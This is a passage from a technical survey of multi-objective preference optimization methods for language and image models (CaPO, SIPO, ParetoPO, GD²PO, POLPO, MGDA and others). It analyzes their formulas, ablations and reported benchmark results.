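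Non-dominated sorting then finds two frontiers for each prompt. The upper one is layer 1, and the lower one contains the images that dominate no other image. CaPO draws a positive example from the upper frontier and a negative one from the lower, after filtering out images that lie on both. In the extortion example, the response that gives the address would be removed from the positives, because it neither dominates another response nor is dominated by one.

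The conversion to win rates keeps the order of the images on every reward, so it has no effect on the frontiers. It matters in the loss, which is

$$L = \big( \Delta R - \beta\,(u^{+} - u^{-}) \big)^2.$$

ΔR is the positive image's average win rate over the three rewards minus the negative image's. As in DPO, u⁺ and u⁻ measure how much training has raised the log-probability of the positive and negative images. Diffusion models don't provide these values directly, so CaPO estimates them from how well the model removes noise from each image. This loss is lowest when the gap between u⁺ and u⁻ matches ΔR, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

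Sorting chooses the images, but the loss still uses an equally weighted average of their rewards to set how far apart training should push them and in which direction. An image that is excellent on one reward and terrible on the others can be on the upper frontier but have a lower average than its negative partner, and the loss then favors the partner. CaPO therefore trains one model for one trade-off and doesn't map out a front.

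Lee and colleagues compared frontier selection with choosing the images with the highest and lowest sums of win rates, and with merging three models trained on single rewards. These are the average scores with the CaPO loss on two image generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3-M):

| Model and selection | MPS | VQAscore | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, no fine-tuning | 11.30 | 0.826 | 5.953 |
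| SDXL, sum | 11.62 | 0.834 | 6.258 |
| SDXL, merged models | 11.44 | 0.835 | 6.259 |
| SDXL, frontier | 11.66 | 0.839 | 6.340 |
| SD3-M, no fine-tuning | 13.39 | 0.908 | 5.793 |
| SD3-M, sum | 13.56 | 0.912 | 5.833 |
| SD3-M, merged models | 13.60 | 0.911 | 5.896 |
| SD3-M, frontier | 13.58 | 0.914 | 5.943 |

Frontier selection beats selecting by the sum on every score, but its lead is usually much smaller than the improvement either method makes over the original model. The exception is aesthetic quality on SD3-M, where most of the gain comes from using the frontier. The advantage also mostly holds with the DPO loss, although selecting by the sum gives a slightly better VQAscore on SD3-M (0.910 against 0.909).

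CaPO also gives different noise levels different weights in the loss, and this mattered more than frontier selection. Without the weighting, the fine-tuned SDXL's win rate against the original SDXL falls from 61.2% to 56.5% on MPS and from 79.2% to 70.8% on VILA. Replacing frontier selection with the sum of rewards leaves the MPS win rate at 61.2% and lowers the VILA win rate to 75.0%.

As in ParetoHqD, the same reward models are used to select the images and score the results. Lee and colleagues also had five people compare each pair of images for 200 prompts. These raters chose CaPO's version over the original 54.5% of the time for SDXL and 53.5% for SD3-M. The gains are real but small, far below the 79.2% win rate under the aesthetic reward model. The raters did not compare frontier selection with selection by the sum, so the evidence for that step comes entirely from the reward models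 used in training.

### When preference labels contradict each other

CaPO creates its own pairs, but many developers have a fixed dataset in which people have labeled the better response on each quality. The labels for different qualities often favor different responses. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports how often this happens in two datasets. In BeaverTails, a collection of safety-related questions, 53.83% of pairs have one response that is more helpful and another that is more harmless. In HelpSteer, which rates general quality, the labels conflict in 11.86% of pairs for three qualities and 17.94% for five.

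The simplest way to use DPO with two sets of labels is to add up the two losses with preference weights w and 1 − w. Suppose the first objective prefers y₁ and the second prefers y₂. With g = β(u₁ − u₂), the loss on this pair and its derivative are

$$L = -w \log \sigma(g) - (1-w) \log \sigma(-g), \qquad \frac{dL}{dg} = \sigma(g) - w.$$

The loss is lowest where σ(g) = w. At w = 0.8, training raises y₁ relative to y₂ until the model's implied preference for y₁ is 80%, and then stops. At w = 0.5, training starts at the optimum, so the pair teaches the model nothing. For a developer who wants an even balance, this makes more than half of BeaverTails useless at the start of training. (Li and colleagues write that the two losses are each other's negatives, but strictly it's only their gradients that point in opposite directions.)

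The damage from conflicting pairs was measured by training on equal-sized subsets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of pairs conflicted. More conflict lowered the front, and in one setting the front at 90% came close to the model before alignment. However, the fronts were also narrower when there were fewer conflicts. Contradictory pairs show how to improve one objective at the other's expense, so deleting them removes some of the range of trade-offs.

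Their method, SIPO, instead adds a third response that is better than both originals on both objectives. This third response can be the preferred one in every pair, so the labels agree. SIPO produces it in four steps:

1. It trains one DPO model per objective.
2. It combines the two models' next-token predictions under six different preference weights and samples responses from each combination.
3. A model writes suggestions for making each response safer and more helpful (or, for HelpSteer, more correct and more detailed), and the combination that wrote the response revises it.
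4. Six models, covering the same range of preference weights, act as reward models. A response passes if all six score it above both originals, and if several pass, SIPO keeps the one with the highest average score.

Li and colleagues call these responses Pareto-optimal, but passing the filter only shows that a response dominates two others according to these six models. They revised responses for 2,500 conflicting BeaverTails samples and 582 from HelpSteer, and ended up with 2,102 and 369 responses for further DPO training.

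On both datasets, SIPO's fronts are above those of MODPO, MOD and two simpler uses of DPO. Li and colleagues report average gains on BeaverTails of 2.1 for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness, but it isn't clear which baseline they used. On this dataset, SIPO improved on MOD, the strongest competitor, mostly in helpfulness.

Two ablations help explain why the method works. Replacing the filter with a random choice hurts more than leaving out the revisions, and on HelpSteer it sometimes makes the result worse than MOD, which involves no further training. So generating more responses isn't enough without a way to select them. Applying the same procedure to pairs whose labels already agreed brought no improvement. This suggests that the gain comes from resolving conflicts, because if it came from extra training on the model's own responses, these pairs should have helped too.

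### What the pool has to contain

Sorting can only select from what is in the pool. If a policy produces a good compromise with probability p, the probability of finding at least one among n samples is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

A response with probability p appears among 16 samples about 15% of the time if p = 1%, and 1.6% of the time if p = 0.1%. The policy that answers the extortionist with "What?" 99.9% of the time gives the best compromise about once in 3,000 tries, so 16 samples would include it only 0.5% of the time. Such a policy is hard to improve with gradients because it is nearly stationary, and hard to improve with rejection sampling for much the same reason. Sorting would still return a first layer, because every pool has one, even if all the responses in it are poor.

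The three methods overcome this limitation to different extents. ParetoHqD's first stage depends on a dataset that, as Gu and colleagues show, has many middling scores and few high ones. Its second stage samples from models that have already improved, which raises p. SIPO's revisions can produce a response that the model would rarely write on its first attempt. CaPO samples only from the original image generator. Lee and colleagues found that it did little to improve SDXL's ability to draw legible text but helped the more capable SD3, whose images presumably included some legible text.

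Repeating the sampling, sorting and training could further improve the pool of responses each time. Li and colleagues stopped after one round because of the cost, and left open whether a model can keep producing responses that dominate its earlier ones. Each round would also pass the reward models' errors on to the next.

### Selecting reward-model errors

A reward model's score is the response's true quality plus an error, so choosing the highest scores favors large errors as well as high quality. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, then on average half of the selected response's apparent advantage is error, regardless of the number of samples. The best-scoring of 16 responses is 1.25 standard deviations of true quality better than average, but its score suggests 2.5. For the best of 10,000, the figures are 2.7 and 5.4. More selection still improves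 quality in this case, but if the errors are occasionally extreme, most of the highest-scoring responses in a large pool may be there because of error.

Random errors in a reward model do limited harm, because the trained model can't learn a pattern from them. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If a reward model overrates responses that contain links, the selected responses will contain many links, and the trained model will produce more of them. A grader with the same bias will then give the trained model a higher score.

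Non-dominated sorting is especially vulnerable to such errors, because one inflated score is enough to put a response in the first layer. If two reward models with independent errors score two equally good responses, the first response has a 75% chance of being non-dominated but only a 25% chance of dominating the second. ParetoHqD and CaPO require only non-dominance when they choose good examples, while SIPO's filter applies a much stricter test, requiring a response to dominate both originals.

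Even the strict filter lets errors through. Li and colleagues scored the selected responses with reward models that were not used in the selection. On BeaverTails, the selected responses scored far higher for harmlessness than the original responses, but 0.4 lower for helpfulness than the responses people had labeled as more helpful. SIPO's own models had rated every selected response better on both, so the shortfall in helpfulness showed up only in the separate models' scores. The selection was still useful despite these errors, because the fine-tuned models improved.

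Another weakness of ParetoHqD is that its rays start from the point set by the single highest score on each reward, so one wrong score can shift them. Suppose both rewards run from 0 to 1 and the two scores of each of the best responses add up to 1.2. With equal preference weights, the ray meets this front where helpfulness and harmlessness are both 0.6. If the harmlessness model mistakenly gives one response a score of 1.5, the ray instead meets the front at about 0.48 for helpfulness and 0.72 for harmlessness. One such mistake in a dataset of 160,000 responses would make the "balanced" model noticeably more cautious.

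*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* has the most direct evidence on how reward models fail when a generator is optimized against them, although its method, PG-OT, isn't rejection sampling. PG-OT trains an image generator by passing gradients through the reward models. For each prompt, it generates 50 images in advance and keeps the non-dominated reward vectors as targets. During training, it matches the reward vectors of new images to these targets by optimal transport, which finds the assignment with the smallest total squared distance. It then adjusts the generator to reduce that distance. The targets are therefore scores that the generator has already reached for that prompt.

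The paper measured how often four reward models agree with people about which of two images is better. CLIP, which scores how well an image matches its text, agreed 60.30% of the time. HPS, a model of human preference, agreed 72.88% of the time, ICT 87.58% and HP 88.47%. The lead of ICT and HP may be somewhat inflated, because both models and one of the two test datasets come from earlier work by some of the same researchers. After 400 steps of training on CLIP alone, the CLIP score rose by 7.27%, while HPS fell by 2.78% and HP by 4.38%.

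In the main run, GPT-4o inspected sample images every 100 steps for signs of reward hacking, meaning higher scores for worse images. It had HPS removed at step 200, after colors became too strong and stripes appeared, and CLIP at step 600, after images became blurry. The two weaker reward models were thus the ones that failed. The average scores gave no reliable warning. One version of the generator could look fine on average while many individual images got worse on some reward, so the paper also counts the images that beat the original generator's on all four rewards, and those that lose on all four:

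| Training | Better on all four (%) | Worse on all four (%) | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 22.74 |
| HPS alone | 8.0 | 3.1 | 22.69 |
| Weighted sum of four rewards | 13.4 | 2.6 | 22.68 |
| Separate ceiling for each reward and prompt | 10.8 | 6.7 | 22.73 |
| PG-OT | 17.1 | 2.4 | 22.82 |

The last column may be the most informative, because PickScore is a preference model that wasn't used in training. PickScore rose above the original generator's level with PG-OT but fell below it with the weighted sum, both for the preference weights in the table and for the three other sets the paper tried. People also preferred PG-OT's images, choosing them over the weighted sum's in about 80% of comparisons and over the original generator's in 76%.

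The paper's explanation for reward hacking is only partly convincing. It shows that the highest attainable score differs a lot between prompts, and argues that hacking results from a loss with the same constant for all of them,

$$L = C - \sum_k w_k R_k(x).$$

But C has no effect on the gradient, so training would be identical with a different constant for every prompt. The problem is that this loss has no ceiling, so training keeps pushing rewards up after a prompt's real improvements have run out. The method in the fourth row of the table sets a ceiling for each reward and prompt, but it does worse than the weighted sum, perhaps because the best scores on different rewards come from different images and no single image can reach them all. Targets from the front avoid this because each comes from the scores of an existing image.

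ParetoHqD, too, has trouble when some prompts allow much higher scores than others. It sorts the whole dataset at once, so it selects those prompts, and the rest may contribute nothing even if they have excellent responses. CaPO avoids this by sorting within each prompt, but it needs several responses per prompt. Neither approach corrects a reward model that prefers the wrong response. A developer needs better reward models for that, or at least a grader that wasn't used in the selection.

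## Can responses be ranked by dominance during reinforcement learning?

GRPO already compares the responses within a group, so a developer can replace its summed reward with a comparison by dominance without sampling more responses. Three methods from 2026 do this, and they differ most in how they treat two responses when neither dominates the other.

On the extortion prompt, the rewards of A (gives the address) and C (refuses in one sentence) both add up to 1.1. GRPO on the summed reward therefore gives both an advantage of 0.43, although they fail in opposite ways. *GDPO* (2026) shows that summing makes different combinations of rewards collapse into the same advantage. Its remedy is to standardize each reward within the group before adding:

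$$A_n = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i A_n^i, \qquad A_n^i = \frac{r_i(y_n) - \mathrm{mean}_i}{\mathrm{std}_i}.$$

With both w_i set to 1, this gives A an advantage of 0.01 and C an advantage of 0.62. C's advantage is larger because harmlessness scores vary less than helpfulness scores in this group, so dividing by the standard deviation gives harmlessness more influence. GDPO is still a weighted sum, but its effective preference weights change from group to group.

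### Layers instead of a sum

*Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* presents ParetoPO, which trains agents that use a Python interpreter or a search engine. It has one reward for a correct answer and another for making few tool calls. The second reward equals exp(−0.7 d), where d is the number of calls beyond the fewest used in any successful attempt at the question so far.

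The agent makes eight attempts at each question, and non-dominated sorting puts them into L layers. Attempt i, in layer ℓ_i, gets the advantage

$$A_i = (L - \ell_i + 1) + b\,\big(\hat r_i - \tfrac12\big),$$

where r̂_i is its weighted sum of rewards, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within the layer, and b is 0.5. Neighboring layers are 1 apart and the second term spans only 0.5, so no attempt can overtake one from a better layer. With equal preference weights, the extortion group gets 1.75 for A, 2.25 for B, 1.75 for C and 1 for D.

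All of these advantages are positive, even D's. GRPO normally subtracts the group's mean, but the paper's formulas and pseudocode leave this step out. A constant added to every advantage cancels on average but adds noise. If all eight attempts score the same, GRPO gives each an advantage of 0, while this formula gives each an advantage of 1 and so reinforces whatever the agent did.

Layers also rank some pairs that dominance leaves open. Suppose the fewest calls so far is one, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the preference weights are 0.6 and 0.4, as in the paper:

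| Attempt | Task reward | Tool reward | Layer | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2 calls | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Wrong, 1 call | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Correct, 3 calls | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Wrong, 2 calls | 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.75 |

The wrong answer with one call gets a higher advantage than the correct answer with three, even though it doesn't dominate the correct answer. The weighted sum would rank the correct answer higher, at 0.70 versus 0.40.

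Before the ranking stage, ParetoPO trains for one epoch on the weighted sum of the rewards, multiplied by a factor that grows when the policy's hypervolume improves. In the pseudocode, this factor is the same for every response in a batch. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the factor cancels, and this stage should be equivalent to training on a fixed weighted sum.

These are some of the results, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics (MATH500) and a 3-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions:

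| Method | MATH500 (%) | Tool calls | Natural Questions (%) | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on accuracy alone | 77.8 | 2.1 | 40.4 | 1.4 |
| OTC-GRPO | 74.0 | 1.3 | 44.4 | 1.0 |
| MO-GRPO | 71.2 | 2.0 | 41.2 | 1.8 |
| ParetoPO | 80.0 | 0.9 | 48.0 | 0.9 |
| ParetoPO without the hypervolume factor | 79.1 | 0.9 | 47.3 | 0.9 |
| ParetoPO without ranking | 77.0 | 1.0 | 46.9 | 1.0 |

OTC-GRPO and MO-GRPO also reward both accuracy and efficiency, but ParetoPO beats them on both measures. Its lead on Natural Questions is similar with a 7-billion-parameter model (50.1% against 44.4%). But the ranking itself adds only 3.0 points on MATH500 and 1.1 on Natural Questions, where the version without ranking already beats every baseline. Removing the hypervolume factor lowers the scores by 0.9 and 0.7 points, although it should make no difference under standard GRPO, so a difference of about a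 point may be noise between runs.

Preference weights still affect the results. With weights of 0.2 for accuracy and 0.8 for efficiency, accuracy on MATH500 falls to 71.5%, and the model averages 0.6 calls per question.

The paper also gives a proof that the ranking stage converges to a point where no small change improves every reward. The guarantee is weaker than it seems because the proof treats the expected update as the gradient of the average advantage in a group. With one reward and no ties, eight attempts fill eight layers and their average advantage is always 4.5. The gradient of that average is then zero for every policy, so the theorem does not constrain where training ends up.

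### Dropping responses whose rewards disagree

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, keep GDPO's advantages but discard responses on which the rewards disagree. The strict version of their method, GD²PO, keeps a response only if no two of its advantages have opposite signs. In other words, the response has to be at least as good as the group's average on every reward, or at least as bad on every reward. The softer version keeps it if

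$$\frac{\big|\sum_i w_i A_n^i\big|}{\sum_i |w_i A_n^i|} > \tau,$$

which measures how much of the signal survives when the advantages are added. Both versions then multiply the advantages of the remaining responses by the fraction of the group that they kept, on the grounds that a group with few consistent responses gives a less reliable update. *MOA* (2025), a method for role-playing agents, had already used a similar idea. It sets the advantage to zero for any response outside the largest subset that fits a partial order.

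In the extortion group, the strict filter keeps B and D and drops A and C. Dropping A changes almost nothing, since its two advantages cancelled. Dropping C loses a response whose combined advantage of 0.62 was nearly as high as B's 0.67. The softer filter would keep C at any threshold below 0.28.

The strict filter also discards more responses as rewards are added. If a response is equally likely to be above or below average on each of M independent rewards, the filter keeps a fraction 2^(1−M) of responses, which is half with two rewards and about 6% with five.

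Liu and colleagues tested GD²PO on tool calling and on helpfulness against safety, and report that it beat GRPO and GDPO on both.

### Conflict labels depend on the other responses

Whether a response conflicts depends on the group's average, which depends on what else the policy sampled. If the policy had sampled A twice and never D, the average would be (0.65, 0.475), and B would be below average on helpfulness and above average on harmlessness. The filter would then drop B and every other response in the group.

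In *GPDPO*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They took a 1.7-billion-parameter model partway through GD²PO training on tool calls and generated four responses to each of 128 prompts. They kept those responses fixed, changed the rest of the group, and counted how often the strict filter's decision changed. The three rewards were correctness, length and format.

| Change to the group | Decisions changed, two rewards (%) | Decisions changed, three rewards (%) |
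|---|---|---|
| Grows from 4 to 64 responses | 16.2 | 27.1 |
| Other responses replaced, group of 4 | 9.2 | 15.9 |
| Other responses replaced, group of 16 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| Other responses replaced, group of 64 | 5.4 | 6.1 |

These rates are high considering how few responses the filter drops. Over the whole of training, it dropped about 9% of responses with two rewards and 14% with three. A filter that dropped responses at random at those rates would contradict itself 16% and 25% of the time. In groups of four, the real filter is better than that, but not by much. (The comparison is rough, since the model may have produced more conflicts at the point when Xu and colleagues tested it.)

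Larger groups make the labels more stable but require more sampling. Whether one response dominates another depends only on those two responses' scores, so it doesn't change with the group.

### Recovering pairs from the dropped responses

Xu and colleagues also found that the filter discards useful responses. Exactly the right tool calls appeared in 23% of the dropped responses when there were two rewards and in 27% when there were three. Nearly nine in ten of the dropped responses dominated, or were dominated by, at least one of the three others in their group.

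Their method, GPDPO, keeps the GD²PO loss and adds a loss on dominance pairs that include at least one dropped response. For a response y_w that dominates y_l, the extra loss is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(u_w - u_l)\big),$$

where u is the average change in the log-probability of a response's tokens since the policy sampled it. This is the DPO loss with two changes: the reference policy moves along with training, and long responses don't count for more than short ones. The gradient flows only through dropped responses, since the main loss already handles the others. In the extortion group, C dominates D and the filter dropped C, so the extra loss raises the probability of C. A stays at zero because it is in no dominance pair.

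Xu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 with four responses per prompt, then tested them on 597 questions from API-Bank, a tool-calling benchmark. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model and rewards | GRPO | GDPO | GD²PO | GPDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, two rewards | 60.5 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 65.0 |
| 4B, two rewards | 64.8 | 65.5 | 64.7 | 66.0 |
| 1.7B, three rewards | 59.8 | 61.1 | 62.5 | 63.3 |
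| 4B, three rewards | 64.2 | 62.3 | 63.3 | 65.3 |

GPDPO comes first in all four settings, which is encouraging, but the individual leads are small. The standard error of each score is about 2 points, and the lead over GD²PO ranges from 5 to 15 questions. Each number comes from a single run, which the paper describes as "selected" without explaining how it was chosen.

The extra loss is also a very small part of the update, which is another reason for caution. With the paper's settings (β = 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 on the whole term), the coefficient on each pair starts at 0.005, whereas the advantages in the main loss have a typical size of 1. Halving or doubling the weight gave accuracies of 63.8% and 63.2%, against 65.0% for the chosen value, but with only one run per weight, this pattern could be noise.

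Second, most of the recovered pairs are rather weak evidence of quality. Xu and colleagues counted the pairs in a GD²PO run with two rewards. In 56% of them, the responses tied on correctness and the winner was longer, since the length reward favors more reasoning, up to 512 words. In another 32%, the responses tied on length, and in only 12% was the winner better on both. Requiring a strict improvement on every reward removes the ties, but it lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 63.5%.

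The most useful ablation keeps the pairwise loss but orders the responses by the sum of their rewards. Accuracy then falls to 61.8%, slightly below GD²PO's. So adding pairs did not help by itself, at least in this run.

### Leaving incomparable responses unranked

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* goes further and derives the whole update from dominance. Its method, POLPO, is for tasks with several pass-or-fail checks, such as the tests for a program. Suppose three programs have these results on three tests:

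- Program 1 passes the first and second.
- Program 2 passes only the third.
- Program 3 passes only the first.

A reward for passing everything gives all three programs zero, so GRPO has no learning signal. A reward for the number of passes puts program 1 above both others and treats programs 2 and 3 as equal. Dominance ranks program 1 above program 3 but doesn't rank program 2 against either.

POLPO turns this into a loss by asking how likely the policy is to produce a ranking that agrees with every dominance pair. Each response has a score s_i, equal to β times the log of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the initial model. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings, fills places from the top. At each place, it chooses among the remaining responses with probability proportional to exp(s_i). The loss adds up the probabilities of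 all rankings that respect the dominance pairs:

$$L = -\log \sum_{\sigma \text{ compatible}} \; \prod_{k=1}^{N} \frac{e^{s_{\sigma(k)}}}{e^{s_{\sigma(k)}} + e^{s_{\sigma(k+1)}} + \dots + e^{s_{\sigma(N)}}},$$

where σ(k) is the response in place k. Three of the six possible rankings put program 1 above program 3. Their probabilities add up to

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_3}},$$

which is the DPO comparison between those two. Program 2 has dropped out, so the loss neither raises nor lowers its score.

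POLPO treats ties like incomparable responses. Two programs that pass exactly the same tests have no order, and nothing forces their scores to be equal. They can still affect the loss through a third program that both dominate.

The derivative of −L with respect to s_i serves as the advantage. When all scores are equal, the advantages in the extortion group are 0 for A, 0.42 for B and C, and −0.83 for D. B and C get the same value because each dominates only D, and POLPO does not rank either above the other. Computing the loss exactly can take time exponential in the group size, but for groups of 8 or 16 it added at most about 0.1% to training time.

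### How well does POLPO work?

The clearest evidence comes from a small artificial task in which a policy fills in three branches of a program that should print "Fizz" for multiples of one number, "Buzz" for multiples of another and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. Each input from 1 to 60 is a separate check. POLPO reached a 90% chance of writing a perfect program after about 100,000 samples, in all five runs for each of three pairs of numbers. GRPO with a reward for passing every check never reached that level in 512,000 samples. With a reward for the share of checks passed, GRPO reached it in three, three and one of the five runs for the three pairs.

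Counting passes can mislead, as it does for the pair 3 and 11. Of the 60 numbers checked, only 33 is a multiple of both, so a program without a FizzBuzz branch can pass 59 checks. A program that handles 33 and the multiples of 3 correctly but has no Buzz branch passes 56. Counting passes ranks the first program higher and pushes the policy away from the FizzBuzz branch. POLPO leaves the two programs unranked because neither dominates the other. After 153,600 samples, a policy trained with GRPO on the pass-rate reward passed 98% of checks on average but had a 0.03% chance of passing the check for 33.

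The results on language models are less clear. This table gives the percentage of tasks on which a response passed every check, averaged over three runs. MBPP is a set of short Python problems with three tests each, and IFM5 has prompts with up to five checkable instructions.

| Method | MBPP, 0.6B model | MBPP, 4B model | IFM5, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, all checks | 41.5 | 66.5 | 56.4 |
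| GRPO, pass rate | 42.5 | 66.6 | 57.1 |
| GDPO | 36.5 | 66.6 | 56.8 |
| DPO on all dominance pairs | 39.7 | 66.3 | 61.0 |
| GRPO with POLPO's coefficients | 40.5 | 66.2 | – |
| POLPO, ranked by pass rate | 42.0 | 67.4 | – |
| POLPO | 44.7 | 67.9 | 61.3 |

POLPO has the highest average in each column. The paper concludes from the two ablations that the improvement needs both dominance and the ranking likelihood, but neither ablation isolates what it is meant to.

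Ranking by pass rate gives the same comparisons as dominance unless a group contains two different outcomes, neither of which dominates the other. On MBPP this happened in at most about 8% of groups for the smaller model and 3% for the larger. So few groups are unlikely to account for the whole 2.7-point gap on the smaller model, where the pass-rate version also varied by about 2 points between runs.

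The other ablation puts POLPO's coefficients, computed as if all scores were equal, into GRPO. But POLPO's own scores probably stay nearly equal too, because β is only 0.001. If training makes a response e¹⁰⁰ times less likely, its score falls by 0.1. The two methods should therefore have very similar coefficients. The gap between the methods may instead come from the learning rate, which was at least 2.5 times higher for POLPO, or from response length, since GRPO averages over a response's tokens and POLPO sums over them.

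On IFM5, ordinary DPO trained on the dominance pairs did almost as well as POLPO, and both clearly beat the GRPO variants. This suggests that the pairs matter more than the full ranking likelihood, though the paper doesn't test a pass-rate version on IFM5.

### What happens when no response dominates another?

A group may contain no dominance pair at all. If the policy never samples D on the extortion prompt, only A, B and C remain, and none of them dominates another. With equal preference weights, the methods then give these advantages:

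| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the summed reward | −0.71 | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| GDPO | −0.12 | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| GD²PO and GPDPO | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| ParetoPO | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| POLPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(GDPO, GD²PO and GPDPO also rescale their advantages over the whole batch, which the table leaves out.)

ParetoPO falls back on the weighted sum within the single layer. This preserves a signal, but one of the kind that the ranking was supposed to replace. GPDPO loses its pairwise term and relies on what GD²PO's filter has kept, which here is only B. POLPO learns nothing from the group. The paper acknowledges this as its main limitation and suggests better sampling strategies as future work.

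How often a group has no dominance pair depends mostly on the number of rewards, as the size of layer 1 does. With two independent rewards, a group of four responses has no dominance pair in only 1 case out of 24, because the second reward must exactly reverse the order of the first. With five independent rewards, a group of four contains 0.375 dominance pairs on average, so at least 62% of groups have none. With eight responses and eight independent rewards, at least 78% of groups have none.

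*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* is the only one of the three papers that reports how many groups have a dominance pair. These are the percentages for three instruction-following tasks, before and after training with POLPO:

| Groups (%) | IFM5 | MulDimIF | MathIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a dominance pair | 47.7 → 14.0 | 74.8 → 11.1 | 75.2 → 52.5 |
| Every response passes every check | 17.4 → 56.5 | 16.0 → 84.4 | 5.1 → 38.9 |
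| Different outcomes but no dominance pair | 0.2 → 1.3 | 0.1 → 0.0 | 1.3 → 0.3 |

The dominance signal fades during training, but hardly ever because of conflict. In most groups without a dominance pair, all responses have identical outcomes, often because they pass every check and there is nothing left to learn. Identical failures are more worrying, because no ranking based on check results can separate the responses. By the end of training on IFM5, all 16 responses fail exactly the same checks in about 28% of groups.

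The pattern was similar on the coding tasks. The share of groups with a dominance pair fell from 76% to about 54% on APPS, a set of competition-style problems, and from 72% to about 50% on AceCode. On MBPP, it was 55–65% for the smaller model and roughly 30–40% for the larger. In every coding dataset, at most about 1% of groups had different outcomes but no dominance pair.

These figures are reassuring for tasks with pass-or-fail checks, where a good response can pass everything and a better program tends to pass more tests, but they provide little evidence about rewards that truly conflict. ParetoPO's experiments don't fill this gap, because they used only two rewards, and accuracy and efficiency improved together. The ParetoPO paper notes that sorting small groups takes little computation even if most attempts are non-dominated, but this doesn't address the loss of signal. Xu and colleagues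 tested at most three rewards, which they name as a limitation. None of the three papers tests the hardest case for dominance ranking, which combines small groups with many conflicting rewards.

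## How do gradient methods detect and resolve a conflict between rewards?

Gradient methods start from the gradient of each reward, g_i = ∇J_i(θ), which is the direction in parameter space in which the average of reward i rises fastest. For a small step of size η along any direction d,

$$J_i(\theta + \eta d) - J_i(\theta) \approx \eta\, g_i^{\top} d.$$

The inner product of g_i and d is therefore the gain in reward i per unit of η. If it is negative, the step lowers reward i.

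Conflicting gradients have a negative inner product, so a small step along either one lowers the other reward. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, define conflict by the cosine of the angle φ between the gradients,

$$\cos\varphi = \frac{g_1^{\top} g_2}{\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|},$$

which has the same sign but doesn't depend on the gradients' lengths. It runs from 1, for gradients that point the same way, to −1, for gradients that point in opposite directions.

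Suppose a model has two parameters, and its gradients for two rewards are g₁ = (3, 0) and g₂ = (−0.6, 0.8). Their lengths are 3 and 1, their inner product is −1.8, and their cosine is −0.6. Their average is (1.2, 0.4). A step along the average has a gain of 3.6 for reward 1 and −0.4 for reward 2, so training on an equally weighted sum of the rewards would make the model worse on reward 2 at this point.

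This happens because g₁ conflicts with g₂ and is also three times as long. If both gradients had length 1 and the cosine between them were the same, a step along their average would improve both rewards. Yu and colleagues argue that conflict is harmful when combined with a large difference in length and high curvature. When curvature is high, the gradients change quickly along the step, so the optimizer overestimates the gain on the dominant objective and underestimates the loss on the other.

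Conflicts can be very common. *AMPED* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained simulated robots with one reward for exploring and another for learning distinct skills. The two gradients conflicted on 78% of samples for a robot arm and on more than 99.9% for two walking robots. These counts don't measure how severe the conflicts are. Two random directions in a million-dimensional space have a negative inner product half of the time, but their cosine is typically only about 0.001 in size.

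### MGDA: the shortest combination

The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) comes from a 2012 paper by Jean-Antoine Désidéri. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted it to deep networks. Of all the weighted averages of the gradients, it takes the shortest:

$$\min_{\alpha}\; \Big\| \sum_{i=1}^{M} \alpha_i g_i \Big\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha_i \ge 0,\;\; \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

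It may seem odd to look for a short update, but the case of two rewards shows why it works. Write the update as d = g₂ + α(g₁ − g₂). Its squared length is lowest where the derivative with respect to α is zero:

$$(g_1 - g_2)^{\top} d = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha = \frac{(g_2 - g_1)^{\top} g_2}{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2}.$$

If the formula gives a value below 0 or above 1, MGDA uses 0 or 1 instead. Otherwise, the equation on the left means both rewards have the same gain. Since d is a weighted average of the two gradients, that gain equals the squared length of d, which is positive unless d is zero.

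In the example, α is 2.8/13.6 ≈ 0.21, so MGDA weights g₁ by 0.21 and g₂ by 0.79. This gives the update (0.14, 0.64) and a gain of about 0.42 for each reward.

With more than two rewards, Sener and Koltun use the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which applies the two-gradient formula repeatedly. It needs only the inner products between the gradients, so for five rewards it works on a 5 × 5 table of numbers, however large the model is. Computing the gradients takes much longer, because each reward normally needs its own backward pass through the network.

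MGDA favors the shorter gradient. If reward 1 is multiplied by 10, MGDA gives its gradient only 2% of the weight, and the gain in reward 1, measured in the original units, falls from 0.42 to 0.06. In a weighted sum, the larger reward dominates instead. MGDA may ignore the longer gradient even when the two don't conflict. For example, if g₂ were (0.6, 0.8), the shortest combination would be g₂ alone.

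A gradient can also be short because its reward is near its maximum. Li and colleagues point out that MGDA may then concentrate on a reward that has little room to improve, so their method, GAPO, rescales the gradients first.

### PCGrad: removing the conflicting part

Yu and colleagues call their own method PCGrad, for "projecting conflicting gradients". It adds up the gradients unchanged if none of them conflict. If g_i conflicts with g_j, it first removes the part of g_i that points against g_j:

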